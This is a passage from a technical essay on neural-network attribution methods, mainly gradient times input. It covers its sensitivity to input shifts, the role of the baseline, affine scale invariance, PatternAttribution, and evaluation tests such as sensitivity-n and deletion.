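The change in gradient times input follows from the chain rule in one line, for any differentiable model and any shift, so the experiments are hardly needed and the maps only illustrate it. The size of the effect on other models is less certain. The team tested one small network on one set of simple images, reported no numerical measure of how far the maps differed, and designed two of the three shifts to cause problems. They acknowledge that they examined only constant shifts, and that normalising the data first in a way that counters the shift would correct many of the methods. Subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset does this, because the shift changes the average and the pixel by the same amount, but it does not protect against other transformations.

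In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) scored the input invariance of plain gradients and 15 smoothed versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Plain gradients scored 0.50 and most SmoothGrad-style versions scored about 0.59 (higher is better). Under the bias construction, the two networks have equal gradients, so any measure of agreement should give plain gradients a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues describe their test as a constant offset in the data "with the same model architecture", which suggests that they may have trained a separate network on the shifted data. The weights would then differ too, and the score would partly measure how much two training runs differ.

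Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the test in its original form. It shifts the inputs by a constant (−1 by default), adjusts the model's bias to match, and reports whether the attributions stayed the same. It accepts only a single number as the shift, so it can't test the checkerboard or cat shifts. Gradient times input must fail at any nonzero shift unless every gradient is zero, so a failure gives no information about the particular network.

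Later sources have also repeated the result without its conditions. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in an online textbook, lists DeepLIFT, the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the methods tested and reports that the explanations changed. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT, and the construction provably leaves the plain gradient unchanged, as the chapter notes two sentences earlier. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) lists gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as methods that are not invariant to constant shifts. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, this is true only if the baseline stays fixed while the data shift. The package's documentation recommends Shapley-based methods, which compare the input with a whole reference dataset, as a solution. These methods are invariant if the reference data shift too, for the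 same reason that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are invariant when the baseline shifts with the data.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests whether conclusions drawn from gradients still hold when someone rewrites a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. It treats the input shift as the closest counterpart on the input side. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving the weights that leave it does not change the output. This rescaling changes the derivatives with respect to those weights but not the derivatives with respect to the input, so the gradient times input scores stay the same.

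Shifts can also arise without any intent to mislead. Higgs and colleagues trained their forecasting network for the Lorenz-63 system on standardised data, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An analyst can score the standardised inputs to the network, or treat the standardisation as part of the model and score the raw variables. The forecast is the same either way. The division doesn't affect gradient times input, but the subtraction is an input shift. The raw scores are relative to the state with all three variables at zero, which is an unstable equilibrium, while the standardised scores are relative to the average state. The variable $z$ is always positive on the butterfly-shaped path, so its raw score always has the same sign as its gradient, but its standardised score has the opposite sign to the gradient whenever $z$ is below its mean.

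## Should an explanation survive a change of zero point?

An input shift certainly changes the scores of gradient times input. Whether this counts against the method depends on an argument that runs through the paper by Kindermans and colleagues and is easier to judge as a list:

1. The original network and the network adjusted for shifted inputs do the same thing to the same data.
2. An explanation should depend only on what a network does to its data.
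3. Gradient times input gives the two networks different scores.
4. Gradient times input therefore responds to something that plays no part in the prediction, which makes it unreliable.

The scores differ by the shift times the gradient, which follows from the chain rule. The claims about the two networks and about explanations are less certain.

### Same pictures, different numbers

"The same data" can mean the same pictures or the same numbers. The original and adjusted networks give the same output for every picture, but they can give different outputs for the same numbers. In the toy network, which returns $2h_1 + 3h_2$, a shift of −1 turns the input (3, 1) into (2, 0) and changes the bias of $h_1$ from −1 to 1. For (3, 1), the original network returns 12 and the adjusted one returns 16. For (2, 0), the original returns 8 and the adjusted one returns 12.

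Kindermans and colleagues say that plain gradients pass their test because the networks have "an identical f(x)". The networks have identical weights but different biases, and they give equal outputs for corresponding inputs. The paper's definition of input invariance also overlooks the difference in biases, since it requires a method to "mirror the sensitivity of the model" to transformations of the input. Each network on its own is sensitive to the shift, as the change from 12 to 8 shows. The outputs stay the same only because the biases are changed too.

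This question therefore doesn't involve implementation invariance, the requirement that equal functions get equal scores. Without this requirement, scores could carry information about a network's architecture, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Sundararajan and colleagues give the practical reason that a network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with several settings of its weights, and training may end at any of them.

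A method can satisfy either requirement without the other. Guided backpropagation passes the shift test but can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, $\max(0, x)$ can be computed by a single neuron $h$ or as $2h - h'$, where $h'$ is identical to $h$. For a positive $x$, guided backpropagation gives 1 for the single neuron and 2 for the pair, because it discards negative values during the backward pass, here the −1 that reaches $h'$. Gradient times input gives both networks the score $x$ but fails the shift test. Kindermans and colleagues present input invariance as an additional axiom, so it needs its own justification.

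One justification for requiring an explanation to survive the shift is that the encoding can be counted as part of the network. The two complete systems then compute the same function from picture to output. If an analyst takes brightness on the original scale as the input to both, the adjusted system computes $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$, and gradient times input gives both the same scores. The scores differ only if the analyst multiplies the gradient by the unshifted values in one system and the shifted values in the other. On this view, the objection to gradient times input is that its scores depend on where the analyst separates the preprocessing from the network.

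### What zero stands for

Moving the zero point changes which image an input of zeros represents. For the MNIST digits, that image is black before the shift and white after it, so the two attribution maps of a digit are relative to different images.

In the toy network, this accounts for the whole difference. After the shift of −1, an input of zeros corresponds to (1, 1) in the original encoding. Subtracting (1, 1) from (3, 1) gives (2, 0), and multiplying that by the gradient (5, −1) gives (10, 0), the same scores gradient times input returned after the shift. The same calculation reproduces the scores after the shift of −4. Each set of scores is a correct first-order estimate from its own starting point.

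The premise that an explanation should depend only on what the network does to its data is therefore false for contributions, which depend on the function, the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues include all three in their definition of attribution. In the investment example, the locked inheritance changed one contribution from 105,000 to 0, and both figures were correct. The premise holds for gradient maps, because a sensitivity is not measured from a baseline.

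Kindermans and colleagues accept this reasoning for integrated gradients, whose reference point they describe as a setting that the method does not determine. They don't extend it to gradient times input, where zero is the reference point. They also object that multiplying by the input rules out features with a value of zero "without justification". This objection is sound, but it concerns the choice of zero as a baseline.

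*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) reports that integrated gradients is not input invariant, but does not mention the baseline. It also illustrates input invariance with a picture that moves sideways, where the highlighted regions should move with it. Mathematicians call both this movement and the addition of a constant a translation, but moving a picture changes which pixel holds which value, while adding a constant, as an input shift does, changes the values themselves.

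### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Economists faced a version of this problem when they studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among people with different demands. Their baseline is everyone demanding nothing, which is a natural zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) studies the more general problem of dividing a change in a function among the variables whose changes caused it. These variables may have no natural zero, so the paper requires affine scale invariance, which it credits to a 1996 manuscript by Yves Sprumont and Yuntong Wang. Its example is temperature, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both the size of a degree and the position of zero.

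Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied the requirement to machine-learning models. They explain that "the zero point and the units of a feature should not determine its attribution". *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives the cleanest definition. Let $T$ be a conversion that replaces feature $x_i$ by $c\,x_i + d$, where $c$ is any number except zero, and leaves the other features alone. An attribution method $A$ is affine scale invariant if

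$$A(x,\ \bar x,\ f) = A\big(T(x),\ T(\bar x),\ f \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the baseline, and $f \circ T^{-1}$ is the model that converts its input back to the old scale and then runs $f$. The input, the baseline and the model are all converted. The input-shift experiments converted the input and the model, but whether they also converted the baseline depended on how the method chose it.

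Some papers print the last conversion in the wrong direction. A footnote in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out this error in versions with $f \circ T$, and the formula in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper has it too. Taken literally, that formula would convert 20 °C to 68 °F, convert the 68 again as if it were Celsius, and feed the resulting 154.4 to a model that expects Celsius.

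Suppose a model predicts electricity demand, which rises by 10 megawatts per degree Celsius on warm days. Today is 20 °C, and the baseline is a day at 10 °C.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature today | 20 | 68 |
| Gradient, megawatts per degree | 10 | 5.56 |
| Gradient times input | 200 | 378 |
| Baseline | 10 | 50 |
| Gradient times (input minus baseline) | 100 | 100 |

The score of 378 is larger because 0 °F is about −18 °C, so it reflects a rise of 38 degrees Celsius instead of 20. If the same slope held at −5 °C, the scores would have opposite signs, −50 in Celsius and +128 in Fahrenheit. Both scales describe the weather accurately, but the two scores are measured from different temperatures and agree only if the baseline is converted too.

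*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a real-data example using a model that predicts house prices in New Taipei City from six features. With the average house as the baseline, a new house had identical integrated gradients scores before and after normalisation, although its feature values were quite different.

Every shift in the experiments by Kindermans and colleagues is a conversion of this kind, with $c = 1$ and a separate $d$ for each pixel. This includes the shift that produced a cat in the map of a digit. Converting the old baseline of zeros gives a new baseline equal to the shift. Subtracting this baseline from the shifted image restores the original pixel values, and the cat disappears from the map.

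### No place for a baseline

A critic can reply that the user of gradient times input has no baseline to convert. Integrated gradients takes a baseline as an argument, so a careful user can change it along with the data, but the formula $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$ has no such argument. Its zero comes from the preprocessing code, whose author probably chose the encoding to make training easier. Two laboratories using different encodings could publish different maps for the same network's decision about the same digit, and readers could not tell from the maps why they differ.

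This is a good objection to how people use the method. It also shows that the problem is an unstated baseline, not unreliable scores, since the scores are exact products of stated numbers. If a report gives the encoding along with the map, readers can work out what zero represents.

Subtracting the baseline's map from the input's map may not be a sound way to add a baseline. Sun and Sundararajan considered a similar shortcut for sharing methods that start from zero and found that it breaks affine scale invariance. In their view, the shortcut describes a change from the initial values down to zero and back up to the final values, instead of the actual change.

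In the toy network, subtracting a baseline's scores doesn't make gradient times input invariant to the shift. At the baseline (0.5, 0), the gradient is (3, −3) and the scores are (1.5, 0). Subtracting these scores from those at (3, 1) gives (13.5, −1). Repeating the calculation after the shift of −1 gives (11.5, −3). The scores at each point change by the shift times the gradient there, and the two gradients differ, so the changes don't cancel.

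The working remedy is to subtract the baseline from the input before multiplying by the gradient:

$$(x_i - \bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the baseline (0.5, 0), this gives (12.5, −1) with or without the shift. The user can also get the same scores by re-encoding the data so that the baseline becomes zero, adjusting the model to match, and applying gradient times input.

### Shifts and rescalings

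One calculation shows how all three formulas behave. Convert every feature to $u_i = c_i x_i + m_i$ and let $f_2$ be the model adjusted for the new values. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial u_i}(u) = \frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The shift $m_i$ does not appear, but the unit $c_i$ does. A gradient map therefore survives a shift and changes under a rescaling. Multiplying by the new value gives the new score of gradient times input:

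$$(c_i x_i + m_i)\,\frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} + \frac{m_i}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}.$$

With no shift, the last term is zero and the score survives any rescaling. With a shift, it survives only where the gradient is zero. If the baseline is converted too, the product is

$$\big(c_i x_i + m_i - c_i \bar x_i - m_i\big)\,\frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} = (x_i - \bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i},$$

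where both $m_i$ and $c_i$ have cancelled. The table applies this to the toy network at (3, 1), starting from a baseline of zeros.

| | Original | Both features shifted by −1 | $x_1$ multiplied by 10 | $x_1$ multiplied by 10, then both shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (30, 1) | (29, 0) |
| Converted baseline | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Gradient | (5, −1) | (5, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
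| Gradient times input | (15, −1) | (10, 0) | (15, −1) | (14.5, 0) |
| Gradient times (input minus converted baseline) | (15, −1) | (15, −1) | (15, −1) | (15, −1) |

Multiplying $x_1$ by 10 makes its gradient smaller than that of $x_2$, so the gradient map would now rank $x_2$ as the more important feature. The input-shift experiments didn't include rescaling. If they had, gradient maps would have failed that test and gradient times input would have passed. Anyone who rejects gradient times input because a change of zero alters it should also reject gradient maps because a change of unit alters them. In practice, the change of unit matters mainly for models whose features have different units.

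Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions after either conversion if the baseline is converted too, because the straight line from the baseline to the input becomes the straight line between their converted values.

An explanation can survive a change of zero point and still be inaccurate. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm whose spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. This is gradient times (input minus baseline), with the first quarter's values as the baseline, so changing units or zero points wouldn't affect these numbers. But they sum to 130.5, while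 spending rose by 86. Integrated gradients gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

Affine scale invariance also covers only conversions of one feature at a time. *Why Groups Matter* (2024), motivated by finance, extends it to conversions that act on a group of related features. Suppose we replace the toy network's features with their sum and their difference, which are 4 and 2 at the input (3, 1). The network becomes $2\max(0, s - 1) + 3\max(0, t)$, and gradient times input gives 8 to the sum and 6 to the difference. These scores can't be matched one by one with the old scores of 15 and −1, but both pairs add up to 14.

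Gradient times input can also change under a nonlinear re-encoding that leaves the zero point fixed. Suppose $f(x) = x$ and the input is stored as $u = x^2$, so that the adjusted model returns $\sqrt{u}$. At $x = 3$, gradient times input is 3 in the first encoding and 9 × 1/6 = 1.5 in the second. This issue arises in practice with photographs, because most image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

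### A rule is not a converted baseline

Integrated gradients from a black image gave the same scores after a uniform shift of the MNIST digits, but not after a checkerboard shift. Every pixel of the baseline was set to the smallest value in the dataset, and this value was recomputed for the shifted data. Such a rule preserves the scores only if the baseline it gives for the shifted data equals the old baseline plus the shift. The smallest-value rule meets this condition for a uniform shift. For a checkerboard shift, the old baseline plus the shift is a checkerboard on black, but the rule can only return an image with the same value everywhere.

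The same check works for any rule. The last column of the table refers to turning each photograph into its negative by replacing every value $x$ with $1 - x$.

| Rule for the baseline | Uniform shift | Patterned shift | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Smallest value in the dataset | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Each pixel's smallest value in the dataset | Survives | Survives | Fails |
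| Each pixel's average in the dataset | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The smallest values fail in the last column because black becomes the largest value in a negative. A rule that survives these conversions is consistent, but the image it produces may still be a poor stand-in for a missing input.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, thought it unfair to compare a black baseline that shifts with the data to a zero baseline that stays fixed, so he shifted the zero baseline too. For a uniform shift of 0.5, this restored the original integrated gradients map. He then added a cross-shaped pattern to both the images and the baseline, which did not restore the map. He concluded that a non-uniform shift produces an entirely new model.

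That conclusion conflicts with the algebra. If the adjusted model satisfies $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$ for every $u$, its gradients along the converted path equal the original ones, whatever the pattern $m$. One possible explanation is that the adjustment wasn't exact, as happens in a convolutional layer, whose shared biases can't cancel most patterns. Tan's theoretical argument compares curves that plot the model's uncertainty for images with a single value at every pixel. The converted baseline contains a cross, so it does not lie on those curves, and their distorted shape is not evidence for or against the conversion.

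### PatternAttribution's way out

PatternAttribution survived every shift in the experiments without anyone converting a baseline. It assumes that a neuron's input consists of a signal, which carries the information the neuron responds to, and noise. To estimate the direction of the signal, it uses the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output across a dataset. For a linear neuron with weights $w$ and output $y$, this direction, called the pattern, is

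$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \mathrm{cov}[x, y]},$$

and input $i$ receives the share $w_i a_i$ of the neuron's relevance. A shift leaves the covariance unchanged. Multiplying an input by $c$ multiplies its $a_i$ by $c$ and divides its weight by $c$, so the shares survive a rescaling too.

Kindermans and colleagues attribute the invariance to a reference point that follows the data, $x_0 = x - a\,(w \cdot x)$. This point doesn't follow a shift $m$ correctly, because $w \cdot x$ leaves out the bias. Converted back to the old encoding, the new reference point differs from the old one by $a\,(w \cdot m)$. The scores stay the same because the next step divides by $w \cdot x$, leaving only the direction $a$. But the printed formula for ReLU neurons doesn't cancel a shift exactly, because its numerator changes by the shift times the gap between the neuron's average output when active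 and its average output overall.

The invariance also has a drawback, because the scores of a linear neuron depend on the input only through the output. Suppose that $y = x_1 + x_2$ and that the two inputs vary independently and equally across the dataset. The pattern is (0.5, 0.5), so PatternAttribution gives the inputs (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same scores, (5, 5). Gradient times input gives them (10, 0) and (0, 10), respectively. In a deep network, PatternAttribution's maps do differ between images with different active neurons, but the formula never uses the value of an individual pixel directly.

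PatternAttribution's assumption about signal and noise also leads to a different notion of importance. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, another records only the hum, and a neuron subtracts the second recording from the first. If the voice contributes 2 and the hum 3, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. The second recording doesn't vary with the output, so the pattern is (1, 0) and PatternAttribution gives the scores (2, 0). These scores are reasonable for locating the voice, but the 0 poorly describes what the neuron computed, because the output would be 5 without the second microphone. Gradient times input gives (5, −3).

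PatternAttribution estimates its patterns from a dataset, so the same network and input can get different scores if the analyst uses different data. It therefore breaks the premise that an explanation should depend only on what the network does to its data, if that phrase means only the function and the input. It takes its reference from the dataset, whereas other methods need a baseline.

Passing the shift test is only weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that returned the same picture for every network would also pass. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution's maps hardly depend on a network's later layers. In one of their examples, replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers only reversed the signs of the map. The evidence is mainly experimental, because the method multiplies weights and patterns entry by entry, and their theory of matrix products doesn't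 cover that, so they couldn't prove that this must happen.

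## Choosing the baseline and testing the scores

Gradient times input measures contributions relative to an input of zeros, and what that input represents depends on the preprocessing. In many common pipelines, it isn't blank or empty.

### What zero means after preprocessing

Most networks trained on ImageNet expect normalised pixels. The preparation code scales each colour channel to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the channel's average over the training photographs and divides by its standard deviation. For red, the average is usually 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so a black pixel enters the network with a red value of (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12, and a white pixel with 2.25. Zero in each channel represents that channel's average. The averages for green and blue are 0.456 and 0.406, so an input of zeros is a uniform, slightly brownish grey.

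In this encoding, the pixels of a black ball on a white background can have nonzero scores, which is impossible when black is 0. But a pixel of the average colour now scores zero, whatever its gradient. Pixels darker than average have negative values, so their scores have the opposite sign to their gradients. The table gives the red-channel scores of three pixels, all with a gradient of 1 per normalised unit.

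| Baseline | Black pixel | Average pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average red (zero after normalisation) | −2.12 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Black | 0 | 2.12 | 4.37 |
| White | −4.37 | −2.25 | 0 |

Other image networks take pixels scaled to between −1 and 1, so an all-zero input is mid-grey. The same input can therefore represent different colours for two classifiers trained on the same photographs.

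Analysts usually standardise tables of numbers column by column. Suppose a model predicts medical risk for patients whose systolic blood pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 20. A patient at 150 enters the model as 1. If the risk score rises by 0.4 per standardised unit, blood pressure contributes 0.4. A patient at 130 gets zero for blood pressure even if the model has learned that 130 is too high. If the model takes raw blood pressure instead, the gradient is 0.4/20 = 0.02, and the patient at 150 scores 150 × 0.02 = 3.0. That score is measured from a pressure of 0, which no living patient has. Measured from a healthy 115, the contribution is 35 × 0.02 = 0.7, which is probably closest to what a doctor wants to know.

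Standardising a yes-or-no column moves zero to the column's mean, a value no patient has. If smoking is coded as 0 or 1 and 30% of the patients smoke, zero now corresponds to 0.3 on the original scale. A non-smoker enters as −0.65 and gets a nonzero score, so not smoking counts as evidence. With the original coding, a non-smoker always scores zero.

In one-hot data, such as the DNA sequences with four numbers per position, a zero means that a letter is absent. But an input of all zeros has no letter at any position, and the network was never trained on such a sequence, so the scores are partly arbitrary. The four numbers at a position always add up to 1, so adding 1 to all four weights there and subtracting 1 from the bias doesn't change the output for any real sequence. Suppose the gradients at a position are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0 for T, and the letter is A. Gradient times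 input gives the position a score of 0.8 before the weights change and 1.8 after, although the output is the same.

A baseline of 0.25 for each letter removes the ambiguity. The position's total is then the gradient for A minus the average of the four gradients, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This total measures how much better A is than an average letter, and it is still 0.5 after the change.

### Measuring from a chosen baseline

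Any of these baselines can replace zero if the user scores each feature by gradient times (input minus baseline). This formula also cancels an input shift when the baseline is shifted by the same amount.

For a linear model with the dataset's average as the baseline, feature $i$ gets the score $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. The scores add up to the output for the input $x$ minus the model's average output, which for a linear model equals its output at the average input. Gradient times input gives the same scores on standardised data, where each feature's average is zero.

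In a deep network, changing the baseline changes only the multiplier, because the formula always takes the gradient at the input. Some practitioners average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, but with this formula that gives exactly the same scores as using the average of those baselines once. Averaging can make a difference for integrated gradients, where each baseline gives a different path and different gradients along it.

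The scores also tend to be more accurate when the baseline is close to the input. At (3, 1), the toy network's scores measured from zero sum to 14 instead of 12. Measured from (2, 1), they are 5 and 0, which sum to the exact output difference of 5 because no neuron switches between the two points. However, scores measured from a nearby baseline explain only the output difference between two similar inputs. Here $x_2$ scores 0 because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

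### Black, average, blurred and sampled images

Each common baseline for photographs suits a different question, and each has its own blind spot.

| Baseline | Question it suits | Pixels that score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | What did the light in this picture contribute? | Black ones |
| Average colour or average image | What did the departures from a typical picture contribute? | Those that match the average |
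| Blurred copy of the picture | What did the detail add to the rough layout? | Those that blurring leaves unchanged |
| Images sampled from the data | How does this picture compare with many real ones? | For gradient times (input minus baseline), those that match the sample's average |

The blurred copy has an advantage for objects of unusual colour because it has no fixed colour, but subtracting it from the original leaves mostly edges and texture. In the six-pixel row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives about (0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0). The difference is (0, −0.33, 0.33, 0.33, −0.33, 0), which is nonzero only on the object and the pixels next to it. Multiplying this difference by any gradient would again give an outline that comes from the image.

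An image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for a network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of common filler, and the network still confidently predicted particular classes for most of them. When such an image is the baseline, a complete set of scores explains the change from one confident prediction to another.

One response is to define neutrality by the model's output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours no class, so that the signs of the scores have a clear meaning. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one for each input. If a model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by hippocampal volume, a positive score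 should mean that the volume moved this person towards the class in question. With a baseline on the boundary, scores from integrated gradients would sum to the person's margin over it.

The idea was tested on synthetic data, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use, because a boundary contains many points. Two of them can give the same feature quite different scores. The guidance therefore also needs a criterion for picking among them, which brings back some of the freedom it was meant to remove.

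*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) drops the chosen input baseline. It specifies only an uninformative prediction, with equal probability for every class, and moves the image step by step so that the network's prediction approaches it. It then adds up the gradients along the way, much as integrated gradients does. Across six ImageNet networks, its clearest improvement was on one measure of quality, and it was competitive on others. The path still ends at some image, and the scores are complete relative to that image, whether or not its prediction is fully uninformative.

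Medical data often has a natural baseline. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) trained a network to recognise seven activities, such as sitting and running, from the electrocardiograms of 54 people, with about 98.5% accuracy. They rejected a baseline of zeros because no heart produces a constant zero signal and because cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest. Instead, they used an electrocardiogram recorded while sitting as the baseline for integrated gradients.

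"Shift-invariant" in the title refers to shifts in time, not to adding a constant to the input. Two recordings can begin at different points in the heartbeat, so subtracting one from the other could compare a peak with a trough. To avoid this, the team slid the resting signal in time by up to one heartbeat and used the position where it best matched the recording.

The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, two small bumps in each heartbeat, while the tall spike between them, the QRS complex, scored low. Getnet and colleagues attribute the low score to exercise changing the spike least. That is plausible, but the choice of baseline also contributes. Once the spikes in the input and the resting baseline line up, the difference between the signals is small there, so the score is small even if the network depends on the spike. The paper doesn't compare the resting baseline with zeros,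 so it supports the choice with medical reasoning rather than an experiment.

The resting baseline also conflicts with the advice from Morasso and colleagues. Sitting is one of the seven activities, so the network should classify the baseline as sitting with high confidence. The scores then explain why the network predicted walking instead of sitting, which is a sensible question here. A baseline on the decision boundary would suit someone who wants to know what determined the prediction.

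Sarpong and Commey conclude in their survey that authors should report the reference point along with the map. They list zeros, the data average, training samples and blurred images as common choices, and the examples above show why a reader can't guess which one was used.

### How much the baseline changes a measured score

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with two variants that take different paths from the baseline to the input. Guided integrated gradients changes the features with small gradients first. Their own spectral version adds the picture's large structures before the fine detail. The table gives DiffID, a score that combines two removal tests described below. Higher is better.

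| Method | Zeros | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score for integrated gradients nearly doubled when the baseline changed from zeros to a blurred copy of the input. The spectral method led it by 0.189 with zeros but by only 0.010 with the blurred copy, so much of the spectral method's apparent advantage depends on the baseline. In the paper's main comparison on the same network, gradient times input scored 0.104 and integrated gradients 0.159, both measured from zeros. That gap of 0.055 is much smaller than the 0.147 between the best and worst baselines for integrated gradients.

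The experiment uses one network and one measure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. It also shows that a zero baseline can be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues call their default baseline a black image, and their published code uses an array of zeros. But they took their networks from a library whose ImageNet models expect normalised pixels, for which zeros mean the average colour. The paper doesn't say whether they normalised. If they did, and the "mean" baseline was the average colour of the dataset, the first two columns would describe the same image and should agree. The columns differ, so either they didn't normalise the photographs or the mean was something else, such as each photograph's own average colour.

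### Sensitivity-n

All of these comparisons need a test of whether scores are right. Ancona and colleagues proposed one that tests numbers instead of appearances. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when those features go to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to } 0).$$

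When $n = 1$, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. When $n$ is the total number of features, the scores must satisfy completeness with a baseline of zero. The toy network at (3, 1) shows how three methods compare.

| Features set to zero | Fall in output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero | Removing one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 12 | 15 | 13.5 | 12 |
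| $x_2$ | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Both | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

Integrated gradients matches only the last row, and removing one feature at a time matches only the first two. No pair of scores could match all three rows, because the effects of removing each feature alone sum to 11, which differs from the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods they studied satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

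They therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For a given input and $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, set each one to zero, and recorded the change in output. They then correlated these changes with the summed scores of each set and averaged the correlation over about 1,000 samples from each dataset. Repeating this for different values of $n$ produced a curve for each method.

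Gradient times input did best where the model was nearly linear. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had correlations close to 1 for every set size. On a tanh network that classified handwritten digits, it matched the effects of removing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods. Scores from removing one pixel at a time are exact for $n = 1$ by construction, but their correlation fell as the sets grew. For large sets, where interactions between features matter more, Ancona and colleagues recommended methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

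A correlation can't detect a wrong scale. If a method doubled every score, the correlation would stay the same, even though the scores would predict twice the actual change. The test also sets features to zero, which is the baseline of gradient times input. A user who wants contributions measured from the average patient or a resting heartbeat should set features to those values instead.

### Deletion and insertion

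Deletion and insertion tests use a method's ranking of the features and ignore the size of the scores. A deletion test replaces pixels with filler one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. A better ranking makes the output fall sooner, so a low total is good. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high total is good. DiffID is the insertion total minus the deletion total.

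The filler is also a baseline, and for a linear model it determines which method scores best. If $r_i$ is the filler for feature $i$, replacing the feature lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Features stay replaced, so the earlier a feature is replaced, the more steps its effect counts in. The total output over all steps is lowest when the features with the largest drops are replaced first. The best ranking is therefore the decreasing order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is gradient times (input minus baseline) with the filler as the baseline. Insertion has the same best ranking.

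The function $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 8 at the input (5, 1). Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 5 and $x_2$ a score of 3, so it ranks $x_1$ higher.

| Filler | Best scores | Deletion total, $x_1$ first | Deletion total, $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 3) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| (4, 0) | (1, 3) | 7 + 4 = 11 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Gradient times input wins with a filler of zeros and loses when the filler for $x_1$ is 4, although the model, the input and the scores are unchanged. Picard and colleagues prove that, with a filler of zeros, gradient times input gives the best possible ranking for a linear model, as do integrated gradients from zero, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks).

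They also claim that the plain gradient performs best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the features. They are right that the best method changes, but the order looks reversed. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so a ranking that puts the most negative weights first gets the best total in a deletion test. In their experiments, however, the noise replaces the pixel and has an average value of 0.5, which on a linear model favours $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ on average.

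Using a removal test to choose between baselines is circular, because replacing features with zero favours methods that measure from zero, and replacing them with the average favours methods that measure from the average. The test can still reveal errors in a nonlinear network, like the gap between 15 and 12 for $x_1$ in the toy network, but it can't show whether zero was the right baseline.

On deep networks, the best-scoring method also changes with the filler. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using fillers that included zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the filler. Their published rankings don't show where gradient times input stood with each filler, so the result tells us more about the reliability of the deletion test than about gradient times input.

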